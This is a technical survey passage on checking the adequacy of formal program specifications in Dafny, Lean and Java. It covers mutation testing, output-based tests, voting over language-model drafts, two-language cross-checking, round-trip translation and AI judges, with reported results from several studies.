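1. IronSpec asks Dafny to prove that the original postcondition implies the mutated one. If Dafny succeeds, the mutant is no stricter than the original, so the program will satisfy it anyway and IronSpec drops it.
2. It drops mutants that make the specification vacuous.
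3. It verifies the complete system again with the mutated specification, and keeps the mutant only if every proof succeeds.

The first filter compares the complete safety property, because tightening a part with negative polarity, such as the left side of an implication, can loosen the whole.

IronSpec also works out which surviving mutants imply others and displays only the strictest. To interpret a surviving mutant, the developer looks at the behaviours that the original specification admits and the mutant excludes. In one case, this reduced a 22-line predicate to a single condition. The developer then chooses a concrete behaviour that meets the condition and decides whether it is acceptable.

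For preconditions, IronSpec looks for looser versions that still verify. For example, it could show that a search routine whose precondition requires a strictly increasing array also verifies for a sorted array with repeated values. Changing the program wouldn't reveal this, because every mutant keeps the same precondition.

Goldweber and colleagues give two reasons for mutating the specification instead of the code. Specifications are shorter, so they produce fewer mutants. They are also logical formulas, so a verifier can often determine which of two is stricter, which nobody can do automatically for arbitrary code. Across all the specifications they tried, 61 mutants survived, and they judged 13 of these to be false positives. That is a far smaller share than MutDafny's, although their figure includes specifications in which they had planted faults.

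### Ten bugs in six verified systems

IronSpec also contains two techniques that don't need a finished program. One is a sanity checker that compares a method's inputs and outputs with the variables in its postconditions. It raises a serious warning if no postcondition mentions any input, or if none constrains any output, and a milder one if the postconditions constrain only part of the output. The checker analyzes the text without running the verifier, so it takes almost no time. It would flag the maximum program's non-negative contract, which never mentions the list, but it would pass the upper-bound contract.

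The other technique is a specification-testing proof, a small lemma about one concrete case. For the sorting specification, a developer might claim that the input [42, 1, 500] with the output [42, 500] violates the postcondition. Dafny can't prove this. The developer then tries the opposite claim, and Dafny proves that the specification accepts the pair. This exposes a bug in the specification, because the output is missing an element. If neither claim verifies, the proof may need hints. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs for small specifications with planted faults, and 21 of them needed hints, averaging 1.7 lines each.

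They then applied all three techniques to six open-source verified systems and found ten bugs in the specifications. The developers confirmed all ten.

| What gave the first hint | Bugs | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checker | 5 | AWS Encryption SDK (2), TrueSat (2), a specification of Ethereum 2.0 (1) |
| Specification-testing proofs | 3 | QBFT |
| Specification mutants | 2 | a distributed validator protocol for Ethereum (1), daisy-nfsd (1) |

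So the technique that takes the least work uncovered half of the bugs. In Amazon's encryption toolkit, the contracts of the `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` methods constrained only some fields of a complicated output. A version of either method that returned a single zero byte, whatever its input, would have verified. Amazon's implementation appeared correct, but the proof didn't guarantee that a later version would be.

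The sanity checker gave only its milder warning here, as it did for four of the five bugs. Each of these four took less than an hour to investigate.

Surviving mutants revealed the bug in the specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified network file server. The specification for reading a file's attributes and for writing to a file also allowed a server that always returns an error. Running the mutants took a few minutes, and the whole investigation took one to two hours. The server's developers already knew of the issue.

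QBFT is a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its proof relies on a specification of what malicious computers can do. That specification was too restrictive because it let them extract signatures from only certain kinds of message, and too permissive because it let them put honest participants' signatures into a proposal without having received them. A third error, in the contract of a function with no body, allowed even an honest computer to send a proposal that already carried enough signatures for final agreement.

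The errors offset each other, so the safety proof succeeded. When Goldweber and colleagues removed the restriction on copying, the proof failed, and they constructed a run in which the protocol violated its safety property. They had begun to suspect the restriction because some surviving mutants implied that the proof would still hold with no malicious computers. They count these mutants among the 13 false positives because limiting an attacker further can never break a safety proof, so the count doesn't reflect that the mutants helped them find the problem.

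### Choosing which one to change

Both kinds of mutation need a finished program, a successful proof, and a verifier that can check a changed version without help. If people wrote the proof step by step in a proof assistant, almost any change to the program may break it, so developers learn little about the specification when it breaks. Before there is a proof, a developer can use the sanity checker and specification-testing proofs. Lahiri's method of altering the outputs in a test suite doesn't need a program either.

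For large systems, changing the specification is more practical than changing the program. QBFT has about 15,000 lines of code and proof, and a full verification takes roughly an hour. At MutDafny's rate of 2.7 mutants per line, it would have about 40,000 mutants. IronSpec generated 276 mutants for the three parts of the specification that had surviving mutants, and each part took between 80 and 162 minutes on a cluster of 21 servers.

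Changing the program works better than changing the specification when the program does something that its proof never establishes. For the method that returns shared elements, IronSpec could try the stricter postcondition with "if and only if", which the correct program satisfies. But Dafny can't prove that postcondition without the additional loop invariant, so the mutant would fail the third filter and IronSpec wouldn't report the gap. Deleting the `if` block exposes the gap because the method then returns no elements and still verifies with the existing invariants.

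Goldweber and colleagues ran into a related problem with their deliberately weak sorting specification. With a correct program, none of the 50 mutants survived, which they attribute to extra loop invariants in the program. If a method is small enough, it is worth trying both directions, starting with a body that returns default values.

### Faults that neither change exposes

Mutation operators produce only the faults that someone thought of. None of MutDafny's original 40 changed the order of a list's elements, so a contract that fixed the elements but not their order could get a perfect score. Silva and colleagues noticed this by reading such contracts and added operators that change the order. IronSpec's single changes are also limited. For example, replacing one comparison or variable doesn't add the clause missing from the upper-bound contract for the maximum program.

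A lack of surviving mutants is weak evidence that a specification is adequate. IronSpec found none for the main safety properties of QBFT and the distributed validator protocol. The bugs in these specifications were in the descriptions of the attacker and other surrounding parts, which a reader focused on the main property might skip.

Language models may reduce the dependence on fixed operators. Silva and colleagues gave 336 of the methods that DafnyCert couldn't settle to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5. For each one, the agent had to write either a different program that verifies or the missing proof. It succeeded on all 336, at a total cost of about $90. A separate program checked each result with Dafny, so the results didn't depend on trusting the agent.

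These searches, like coverage measures, miss faults that the program and the specification share. For example, if a program meant to return the maximum of a list returns the sum instead, and its contract also requires the sum, DafnyCert would certify the contract as strong.

The annotators had called one of the 218 labelled contracts weak, but DafnyCert proved that it admits exactly one output for each input. Silva and colleagues compared the contract with the English description of the task and found that it specified a different behaviour.

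## Testing a specification against right and wrong outputs

Mutation needs a finished program that already verifies, but we can test a specification before the program or the proof exists if we know the right outputs for a few inputs. For each input, we check that the specification accepts the right output, then look for a wrong output that it also accepts. IronSpec's specification-testing proofs do this for cases that a developer writes by hand, and other tools generate the wrong outputs automatically.

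For the list [5, 3, 7], the right maximum is 7. Suppose we try every whole number from 0 to 10 as the result.

| Contract | Results it admits | Number admitted | Wrong results admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | 0 to 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Upper-bound | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Exact | 7 | 1 | 0 |

All three contracts accept 7, the maximum of [5, 3, 7], so testing only the correct output would not distinguish them. The upper-bound contract also accepts 8. A single accepted wrong output like this is enough to show that a contract is too weak, and it is easy to understand. A surviving mutant of a program is harder to interpret, because it may behave exactly like the original. A contract that rejected 7 would be too strong, unless the test itself was wrong.

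The share of wrong outputs that a contract rejects is a limited measure of its strength, because it depends on which outputs we test. The upper-bound contract rejects seven of the ten wrong candidates above, or 70%. If we tested 0 to 100 instead, it would reject seven of the 100 wrong candidates, or 7%.

### Proving each case with a solver

Lahiri proposed in 2024 that the verifier should judge each case. His tool replaces the method's body with assignments that set the input x to a test input i and the output y to the known right output o. It then asks Dafny to verify

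{true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}

where φ is the postcondition. If Dafny verifies the right output for every test, the tool substitutes up to five wrong outputs per test and asks again. To make a wrong output, it flips a Boolean, adds a number from 1 to 10 to an integer or subtracts one, changes or appends a character, or drops or inserts an array element. The contract's completeness score is the share of wrong outputs that Dafny fails to verify.

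One test for the shared-elements task has the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] and the right output [4, 5]. GPT-4's contract rejects [6], but it accepts the incomplete outputs [4] and [5] because it doesn't require the result to contain every shared element. The contract scored 0.6, although the experts labeled it "strong".

Lahiri's tool handled 64 of 153 Dafny specifications. With a few exceptions, those that experts had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below that. At least two more contracts labelled strong turned out to be weaker than the task required. One, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, stated only that no difference exceeds the result, which is the same flaw as in our upper-bound contract.

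Many of the other 89 specifications failed because the tool could not read the Dafny files correctly, which better engineering would fix. Some failed because the solver could not prove that a right output was acceptable. For example, to confirm that 97 is prime, the solver must rule out every divisor from 2 to 96, but solvers do not usually try values one by one. Proofs about loops avoid this problem because the loop invariant already covers the values tried so far.

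Dafny can also fail to verify a wrong output because the solver gave up, so a failure doesn't prove that the contract rejects that output. Lahiri conjectures that this is rare. Since Dafny has already verified the right output, and the two proofs differ in a single value, the solver probably needs much the same reasoning for both.

### One assertion for every wrong output

A test method can check a specification against all wrong outputs at once. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had language models write contracts and proof hints for 110 Dafny programs that came with such tests. Each test calls the method and asserts something about the result. Dafny uses only the method's contract to verify the call, so it can prove the assertion `i == 1` only if the contract excludes every result except 1.

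One task is to return a position where a value occurs in an array, or −1 if it doesn't occur. A draft contract stated what −1 means and what results of 0 or more mean, but allowed any result below −1. Because the contract accepted −2 for every input, all the test assertions failed.

Output mutation could miss this flaw. If we search [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2, the right answer is position 1, counting from 0. If we then try the four other results within 2 of it, which are −1, 0, 2 and 3, the draft rejects them all. The tests would expose the flaw only if one of them had −1 or 0 as its right answer, because we would then try −2, the wrong result that the draft accepts.

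Lahiri rejected an equivalent check for two reasons. The check gives only a yes or no, so the shared-elements contract would get no credit for what it does exclude. It also fails when a task has several right answers. Faria and colleagues list the right answers in such cases. For example, a search of [3, 2, 1, 3] for 3 may return 0 or 3, so they assert `k == 0 || k == 3`.

A contract that is too strong passes such a test. For example, if the contract requires the first position, the result must be 0, and the assertion still holds. Faria and colleagues therefore add assertions that should fail, such as `k == 0` alone, and rerun Dafny with each in turn. If one of them verifies, the contract is too strong. Similarly, if Dafny accepts a call that breaks the intended precondition, the contract's precondition is too weak.

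Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In seven, the method satisfied its contract and only the tests failed, because a postcondition was weak or missing. Without the tests, these attempts would have counted as successes. The researchers also compared the final contracts for all 110 programs with their own. Three had preconditions that were too weak, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. Assertions that should fail exposed all four. The researchers conclude that the tests revealed every specification defect. But they had refined most of the tests themselves, for short programs they understood well, so other people's test suites will probably catch fewer defects.

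This method can also raise false alarms when the solver needs a hint to complete a proof. For example, the solver may not prove that 10 isn't prime until someone adds the assertion `10 % 2 == 0`, which means that 2 divides 10.

### Running the postcondition

A tool can also evaluate the postcondition on concrete values, like any other code, instead of using proofs. Before Lahiri's work, Endres and colleagues did this for postconditions in mainstream programming languages, checking them against the outputs of a reference program and of buggy versions that a language model had written. Evaluation is fast, taking one pass through the list for the maximum contracts, and it gives a definite answer for each input and output.

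Lahiri used solvers because contracts in languages such as Dafny often contain parts that a computer can't run. They may use ghost variables, which exist only for the proof, or make claims about infinitely many values. Suppose a postcondition says that some whole number k exists with k × k equal to the result. If the result is 8, trying values of k one by one will never show that none works, unless we notice that k can't be larger than 8.

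LeetProof, a tool by Feng and colleagues, looks for such limits. It generates a contract, a program and a proof in Lean from an English task description, and it tests the contract before writing any code. When a formula claims that a suitable value exists, LeetProof collects expressions from the formula's inequalities, tries to prove that one of them is an upper limit, and then tests every value up to it. This works for most claims about arrays, where the value is usually a position, but other claims are still hard to test.

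Feng and colleagues also tried proving each test, as Lahiri does, but even simple proofs took a lot of resources in Lean. Random testing found the same kinds of defect with a fraction of the resources.

### Searching for a second acceptable output

In LeetProof, a language model drafts the contract together with about ten test cases, each with an input and its expected output. Another model call reviews the draft. The tool then checks three things for each test:

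1. The input satisfies the precondition.
2. The expected output satisfies the postcondition.
3. No other output satisfies the postcondition for that input.

The third check tries random outputs and then small changes to the expected one. It may flip a Boolean, change a number slightly, swap the two halves of a pair, or alter, delete or insert an element of a list. Small changes matter because a weak contract often accepts outputs that resemble the right one. In the shared-elements task, deleting one element from [4, 5] gives [4], while a random list would rarely contain only shared elements.

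In the rotated-array task, the function must decide whether an array is a rotated copy of a sorted one. The draft precondition required more than one element, and the draft postcondition was

result = true → the array is sorted and rotated

One test had the input [1, 2, 3] and the expected output true. The array has three elements, so the first check passes. It is a sorted array rotated by zero positions, so the second check passes too. For the third check, the tool tries the output false. This makes "result = true" false and the whole implication true, so the contract accepts false as well. The same happens for every array, so a program that always returns false satisfies the contract.

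With "if and only if" in place of the arrow, the contract rejects false for [1, 2, 3], and the third check passes.

The outcome depends on which tests the model wrote. The array [2, 1, 3] is not a rotation of a sorted array, so its expected output is false. The draft allows true only if the array is sorted and rotated, so it rejects true here and passes the test. A test suite in which every expected output is false would never expose the mistake. Likewise, [1, 2, 3] doesn't reveal that the draft precondition wrongly excludes short arrays, but a one-element array would.

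### Defects in published reference specifications

Feng and colleagues ran the same three checks on the reference contracts in two published Lean benchmarks. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides 189 programming tasks with descriptions, programs, contracts and tests, and CLEVER has 161 tasks. Random testing found 13 defects in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER within a day on one laptop, without a language model.

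| Benchmark | Defects | Postcondition too weak | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 16 of 189 (8.5%) | 12 | 4 wrong postconditions |
| CLEVER | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | 16 | 1 fault in the reference program, 1 possibly wrong specification |

Feng and colleagues found the three extra defects in VERINA by using Aristotle, an AI prover for Lean, to compare the reference contracts with their own. That comparison took about eight hours, while random testing found the first 13 defects in nine minutes. VERINA's creators have acknowledged 15 of its 16 defects, and CLEVER's have acknowledged all 18.

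At least two members of Ye and colleagues' team reviewed each task, and the team wrote at least three negative tests for it (one if the output is Boolean), each using an invalid input or wrong output that the contract must reject. All the reference contracts passed, yet 12 of them admit wrong outputs. A random search found most of the defects because it isn't limited to wrong outputs that somebody wrote down.

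### What the 97.4% counts

Feng and colleagues also report that LeetProof's own contracts match the intent of the task in 97.4% of cases. They tested 188 of VERINA's tasks, leaving out one with an unusual data structure. Aristotle tried to prove each generated contract equivalent to the reference, and the team read the contracts for which it found no proof.

| Generated contract compared with the reference | Tasks | Counted in 97.4% | Counted in 89.9% |
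|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 150 | yes | yes |
| Differs because the reference is defective | 16 | yes | yes |
| Has a slightly different but valid precondition | 14 | yes | no |
| Differs because the description is ambiguous | 3 | yes | yes |
| Adds a restriction that the task doesn't state | 2 | no | no |
| Wrong | 3 | no | no |
| Total counted | | 183 | 169 |

The 97.4% covers every contract outside the last two groups, which is 183 of 188 (strictly, 97.3%). Feng and colleagues also report that the first four groups contain 169 contracts (89.9%), but those groups contain 183. The lower total omits the 14 contracts with different preconditions, probably because of an addition error.

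Of the 188 contracts, 150 (80%) are equivalent to the reference. The other 33 counted in the 97.4% depend on the judgement of the people who built LeetProof. That judgement is well supported for the 16 defective references, since VERINA's creators agreed that nearly all of them were defective.

Random testing contributed little to the final accuracy. It caught two of the seven faulty contracts that had passed the AI judge. The other five were all too strong. Two had a tie-breaking rule or similar restriction, and three had limits that exclude correct outputs in unusual cases. The model's own test cases happened to satisfy those limits, so none of the three checks failed. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because searching for a second acceptable output can reveal that a contract is too weak even when the same model wrote the test, while a contract that is too strong fails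 only on a test that covers the excluded case.

### Using a trusted contract to sort the outputs

VERINA scores a generated contract against a reference contract, which defines the right outputs. It tests separately whether the generated precondition accepts every input the reference accepts and whether it accepts any others. For valid inputs, it runs the same two tests on the outputs the generated postcondition accepts.

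The evaluator first tries to prove each claim. If that fails, it substitutes the values from the tests and lets Lean decide the result where it can. When variables remain, it searches for a counterexample with random values. It also runs the procedure on the negation of each claim and keeps the more definite of the two results. If neither gives an answer, the result is "unknown". Ye and colleagues report a range for each model, counting unknown cases as failures at the low end and as successes at the high end.

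In one task, a function removes the element at position k from an array, so k must be less than the array's size. If a model writes "k is less than the size minus 1", a test that removes the last element of a five-element array shows that the precondition is too strict. If it writes "k is less than the size plus 1", a negative test with k = 5 on the same array shows that it is too loose. Ye and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, call the stricter precondition "unsound" and the looser one "incomplete".

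A reference contract can accept several right outputs, such as [4, 5] and [5, 4] in the shared-elements task, so this method doesn't have to assume there is only one. But mistakes in the reference affect the scores. If the reference for the shared-elements task were GPT-4's weak contract, the evaluator would mark the exact contract as too strong for rejecting the empty list. The same could happen with the 12 weak references in VERINA.

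### Finding out which clause to fix

An author can't tell from a single score how to repair a contract. *Spec-Harness* illustrates this with a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a precondition that accepts only the characters from "A" to "z" and a postcondition that requires only that the method turn a lower-case letter into some capital letter. The precondition is too strong because it excludes "+", and the postcondition is too weak because it allows the method to return "B" for "a".

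The Completeness Rate, an older measure from the benchmark FormalBench, is a mutation score that counts every program mutant that fails to verify, for whatever reason. It uses 33 mutants for this method.

| Contract | Completeness Rate |
|---|---|
| Empty (`ensures true`) | 0.09 |
| The model's contract | 0.36 |
| The model's contract without its precondition | 0.39 |
| Exact | 0.94 |

The empty contract should score zero but gets 0.09 because the verifier, OpenJML, can't prove a range check inside some mutants, a failure unrelated to the contract. Removing the bad precondition fixes one of the two faults but adds only 0.03, and that gain comes from another failed range check. The exact contract can't reach 1 because two mutants behave like the original. The measure ranks the contracts correctly, but an author who sees 0.36 can't tell whether to change the precondition or the postcondition,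 or whether to tighten or loosen it.

*Spec-Harness* uses four scores instead. As in Lahiri's method, it removes the method's body and fixes the input and output.

| What the contract should do | What a low score means | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accept right outputs | postcondition too strong | loosen it |
| Reject wrong outputs | postcondition too weak | tighten it |
| Accept inputs on which the program works | precondition too strong | loosen it |
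| Reject inputs on which the program fails | precondition too weak | tighten it |

For the letter-swapping method, the input "a" with the wrong output "B" lowers the second score. The input "+" lowers the third score and also the second, because a contract accepts every output for an input that its precondition excludes. When both scores are low, it makes sense to repair the precondition first.

The tool also doesn't rely on Lahiri's conjecture about failed proofs. For each case, the verifier tries to prove that the contract accepts the values and, separately, that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, the tool doesn't count the case.

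The right outputs come from running a reference program on inputs chosen to reach as many of its branches as possible. This makes it easy to build tests for hundreds of methods, but if the program has a bug, its wrong outputs count as right in the tests.

Of 14,934 contracts that had passed a verifier, 65.2% accepted at least three-quarters of the right outputs, 40.1% rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones, and 35.6% did both. Some of the contracts came from Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and removes any clause the verifier refutes. A verifier never refutes a precondition, so Houdini keeps preconditions that contradict each other. In 90.7% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid test input. Trying to prove `false` from each precondition would have found the contradictory ones without any tests.

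Two doctoral students rated 100 of the contracts without seeing the scores. Their judgements of adequacy matched the verdict from the two postcondition scores in 67 cases, and most disagreements were about preconditions that rejected valid inputs. On the 55 contracts where the Completeness Rate was defined, its correlation with the students' completeness ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for the new postcondition score. The Completeness Rate therefore seems better for ranking contracts, although the postcondition ruled out only 27% of the mutants that this measure counted as detected.

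Coding agents can use the four scores while they write a contract. With this feedback, the share of tasks on which OpenAI's Codex met both postcondition targets rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another, measured on tests it hadn't seen. Two other agents gained less, and only one of their four gains was statistically significant. Those two agents also produced fewer contracts that verified, since a stricter contract is harder to prove. The comparison agents had only the verifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether four scores help more than one good score would.

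A specification can also score well on average and still have a serious fault. Suppose four of the five tests for the rotated-array task have the answer false. The draft postcondition, which uses "implies", rejects the wrong output in those four tests and accepts it in the fifth. It scores 0.8 for rejecting wrong outputs, above the target of 0.75, although a program that always returns false satisfies it. A reviewer should look at each wrong output that a contract accepts, whatever the average.

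### Several right answers and untested inputs

Checking for a second acceptable output raises a false alarm whenever a task has more than one right answer. LeetProof's definition of a precise contract allows several right outputs, but its third check assumes there is only one, which suits most programming puzzles. In the search task, this check would report position 3 as a fault when the expected answer is 0, although both positions are correct.

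A person can dismiss that alarm, but an automated pipeline passes it back to the model that wrote the contract. The model can most easily clear the alarm by requiring the first position, which makes the contract too strong. Feng and colleagues attribute their two contracts with unstated restrictions to a preference for specifications with a single answer, and the third check favors such specifications. Listing all the right answers, as Faria and colleagues do, avoids the problem if someone knows them all.

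Untested inputs are a more serious limit, because a fault that appears only on those inputs goes unnoticed. For example, a contract for finding the *leftmost* position of a value might require only that the value be at the returned position. For the value 20 in [10, 20, 30], this contract correctly accepts only position 1. The fault appears only when the value occurs more than once, so tests without repeated values miss it however many wrong outputs we try.

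Choosing inputs by code coverage, as *Spec-Harness* does, may not help here. A simple program for this task scans the array from the left and returns the first match, or −1 if there is none. One test that finds the value and one that doesn't execute every branch, and neither needs a repeated value.

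## Checking a specification when there is nothing trusted to compare it with

Often an author has only a request in English and a draft specification that a language model wrote from it, with no finished system or known correct outputs to check the draft against. The author can still compare the draft with other drafts, have a model translate it back into English, ask a model to judge it, or show it to a person. A model used as a checker may misread the request in the same way as the model that wrote the draft, in which case the wrong draft passes the check.

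### Several drafts and a vote

The simplest method is to have a model formalise the same request many times and keep the most common result. Drafts that look different can mean the same thing, so a solver compares them in pairs. For each pair, it searches for an input and output that one draft admits and the other rejects. If it proves that none exists, the two drafts go into the same group, and the final specification is taken from the largest group. Thirty drafts need at most 435 comparisons.

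*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, by Dai, Liu and colleagues, includes a case where the vote fails. The task is to return the largest position at which a list falls, meaning that the element there is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if the list never falls. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the answer is 1, counting from 0. Out of 30 drafts by the model Qwen3.6-Flash, eight had the meaning

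result = −1, or result is the largest position at which the list falls

This formula accepts 1 for the example, but it also accepts −1 for every list. Only five drafts were right, and these allow −1 only if the list never decreases, so the vote selects the wrong formula. A program whose loop stops one position too early, and so returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], satisfies the selected formula.

The model probably repeated this mistake because the request contains the words "or −1", which are easy to mistranslate as a logical "or". More drafts wouldn't help, because if the model writes the wrong formula 27% of the time and the right one 17% of the time, a larger sample makes the wrong formula more likely to outnumber the right one.

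We can estimate how much agreement between two drafts is worth. Suppose each draft is right with probability p, independently of the other, and two wrong drafts have the same meaning with probability c. Two drafts agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong in the same way, which has probability (1 − p)²c. So

P(right, given that they agree) = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²c)

Dai and colleagues measured c, the chance that two wrong drafts agree, on two sets of programming tasks. It was 25% on HumanEval+, which has 161 short tasks, and 10% on LiveCodeBench, which has 175 harder competition problems. On LiveCodeBench, about one in five drafts that parsed was right, so p is about 0.2. With c = 0.10, agreement raises the chance that a draft is right from 20% to 38%. If c were 0.25, agreement would leave that chance at 20%.

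This estimate is optimistic, because the right drafts are concentrated in a few tasks. On 87% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, none of the initial drafts was right, so any two that agreed shared a mistake.

Using several models might make the errors more independent, although Dai and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that different models also make the same errors. Their experiments never mix models, so they don't show how much a second model would help.

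### Writing the request in two languages

Dai and colleagues keep the same model but make it express the request in two formal languages with different structures, which they call contrapuntal languages. They build a new pair for each task:

1. The model writes ten drafts, called seeds, in ordinary first-order logic.
2. An algorithm cuts every seed into fragments in two different ways. Each set of fragments becomes the vocabulary of a small language.
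3. The model formalises the request ten times in each language.
4. A program expands these drafts back into ordinary logic, and the solver Z3 compares each draft in one language with each draft in the other.
5. The method accepts a draft if Z3 proves it equivalent to at least one draft in the other language.

To see what "different structure" means, take the exact contract for the maximum program, "result ≥ every element, and result is in the list". These two languages can both express it:

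| Language | Vocabulary | The contract |
|---|---|---|
| First | A(…) = "result ≥ every element, and …"; B = "result is in the list" | A(B) |
| Second | C(…, …) = "… and …"; D = "result ≥ every element"; E = "result is in the list" | C(D, E) |

Both versions expand to the same formula, but the first is a tree with two nodes and the second a tree with three, so the model can't turn one into the other by renaming the parts. If it could, comparing the languages would be little better than voting.

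The algorithm uses Z3 to choose the cuts, subject to two conditions. Both languages must be able to express every seed, since a correct draft needs a counterpart in the other language, and no seed may have the same tree shape in both languages. The conditions apply to every seed because the correct ones are unknown.

In the falling-list task, both languages included fragments of the correct seeds that prevent −1 from being accepted for every list. The model used these fragments in both languages, and the matching drafts were correct. Dai and colleagues also tried building each language from a different half of the seeds. One language then produced no correct drafts, so the seven correct drafts in the other had no match, while a wrong draft had matches. Across both sets of tasks, this version lowered the share of accepted specifications that were correct by an average of 15%.

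### What the method accepts

Dai and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini and with Qwen3.6-Flash, with and without its reasoning mode. Each method could use up to 30 model responses per task. They judged the accepted specifications on the outputs of a reference program and on wrong outputs from buggy variants, 779 for HumanEval+ and 2,587 for LiveCodeBench.

The accepted specifications rejected 98.6% of the buggy variants on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with averages of 92.8% and 78.3% for the best competing method in each setting. These figures exclude specifications that were too strong, meaning those that rejected a correct output. The table gives the share of accepted specifications that passed every test in both directions, averaged over the three model settings.

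| Method | Tasks with anything accepted: HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Accepted specifications that passed every test: HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages | 29.8% | 8.8% | 60% | 57% |
| Vote | 73.3% | 48.8% | 52% | 43% |
| Round trip | 64.6% | 52.0% | 49% | 28% |

The round trip translates a draft into English and back. The initial drafts included a correct one on only 39.2% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Dai and colleagues treat these percentages as the most that any method could get right. So on at least a third of the tasks in each set, the vote accepted only incorrect specifications. The main advantage of the two-language method is that it usually accepts nothing when no draft is correct.

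Even so, about four in ten of the specifications it accepts fail at least one test. Some of these specifications may be correct, because a solver timeout also counts as a failed test. The LiveCodeBench results come from only about 15 tasks per model setting.

Using a second language also made errors only somewhat more independent. The share of wrong pairs with the same meaning fell from 25% to 22% on HumanEval+ and from 10% to 6% on LiveCodeBench. With p = 0.2, the LiveCodeBench change would raise the chance that an agreed draft is right from 38% to about 52%.

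Dai and colleagues examined 216 failures. In 39% of them, the method accepted a wrong specification, mostly on tasks where no seed was right. In the rest it accepted nothing, sometimes because the drafts in one language were invalid, for example with a syntax error, and sometimes because Z3 couldn't decide whether two drafts were equivalent. The method used about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting and 2.5 times as many as the round trip.

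### When the drafts disagree

One HumanEval+ task gives two words and asks whether the second, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first. The request doesn't say what the answer should be when the second word is empty. Of 30 direct drafts by Qwen3.6-Flash, 22 were valid. Thirteen of these required the answer "true" for an empty second word, and two required "false". A vote would have picked "true" without revealing that the request left this case open.

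In one of the two languages, eight of ten drafts required "false", while in the other, all ten required "true". Anyone who saw only one set would have thought the model was sure. The disagreement showed that the request left the answer open, but it couldn't show which answer the user wanted. The benchmark's reference program returns "true", but "false" is also a reasonable reading, so only the person who made the request can decide.

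### Translating the draft back

In round-trip verification, a model formalises the request, translates the formula into English, and formalises that translation. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first. When a rule failed, a model identified the step that had gone wrong and tried to repair it, which raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%.

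The second formula comes from the back-translation, so the solver never compares either formula with the original request. Suppose the draft for the shared-elements task is GPT-4's contract, which omits a condition and so accepts the empty list. A model can describe this contract accurately in English and turn the description back into the same contract, which then passes the check. Amrollahi and colleagues recognise that the check misses an omission shared by both formulas.

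Passing the check is still some evidence that a formalisation is right, perhaps because a model that struggles with a rule tends to make different mistakes each time. A separate language model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, classified the English back-translation as unrelated to the original rule or contradicting it for 16% of the passing rules and 29% of the failing ones. One of the researchers also read 25 formalisations without knowing the solver's verdicts, and found that one of the 14 that passed was slightly wrong, compared with three of the 11 that failed. This sample is too small to give reliable error rates.

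A better use of the back-translation is to compare it with the request. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali do this clause by clause, in both directions, in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026). The draft may be too weak if the back-translation omits part of the request, and too strong if the back-translation adds something that the request doesn't contain.

### Asking an AI judge

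A direct judge is a model that sees both the request and the specification and decides whether they match. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) suspected in *claimcheck* that seeing the request biases the judge, because a model that has read "sort a list" is likely to interpret the formula as describing sorting. In their tool, one model describes the specification in English without seeing the request, and a second model compares this description with the request.

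One of their examples is a method that should remove the first element of an array. Its contract requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which leaves out the last element instead. The first model described the result as all elements except the last, and the second flagged this as a mismatch with the request.

Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. About a third of the statements were edited versions that kept the original meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. Each score in the table is the average of the share of faithful statements that the judge accepted and the share of defective ones that it rejected. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

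| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Direct judge, told which rewrites are harmless and which errors to look for | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| Blind description, then judge | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

The blind method rejected 94.5% of the defective Dafny contracts, all of which had passed the verifier, and wrongly rejected about 8% of the faithful ones. When the first model could see the request, the share of defects caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points across the four languages, which supports the suspicion about bias.

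The two-step method's advantage over a direct judge depends on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge they tried, scored between 91% and 95% as a direct judge, and the two-step method was within a point of the better-informed direct judge. In that comparison, the second model of the two-step method also saw the formal statement. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this version had done worse than the fully blind one, so a strong judge might still gain something from the blind version.

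These tests probably overstate how well a judge would do on real drafts. The defects came from deliberate edits to short textbook contracts and competition problems. In the Isabelle and Rocq sets, most of the defective statements were negations of the correct ones.

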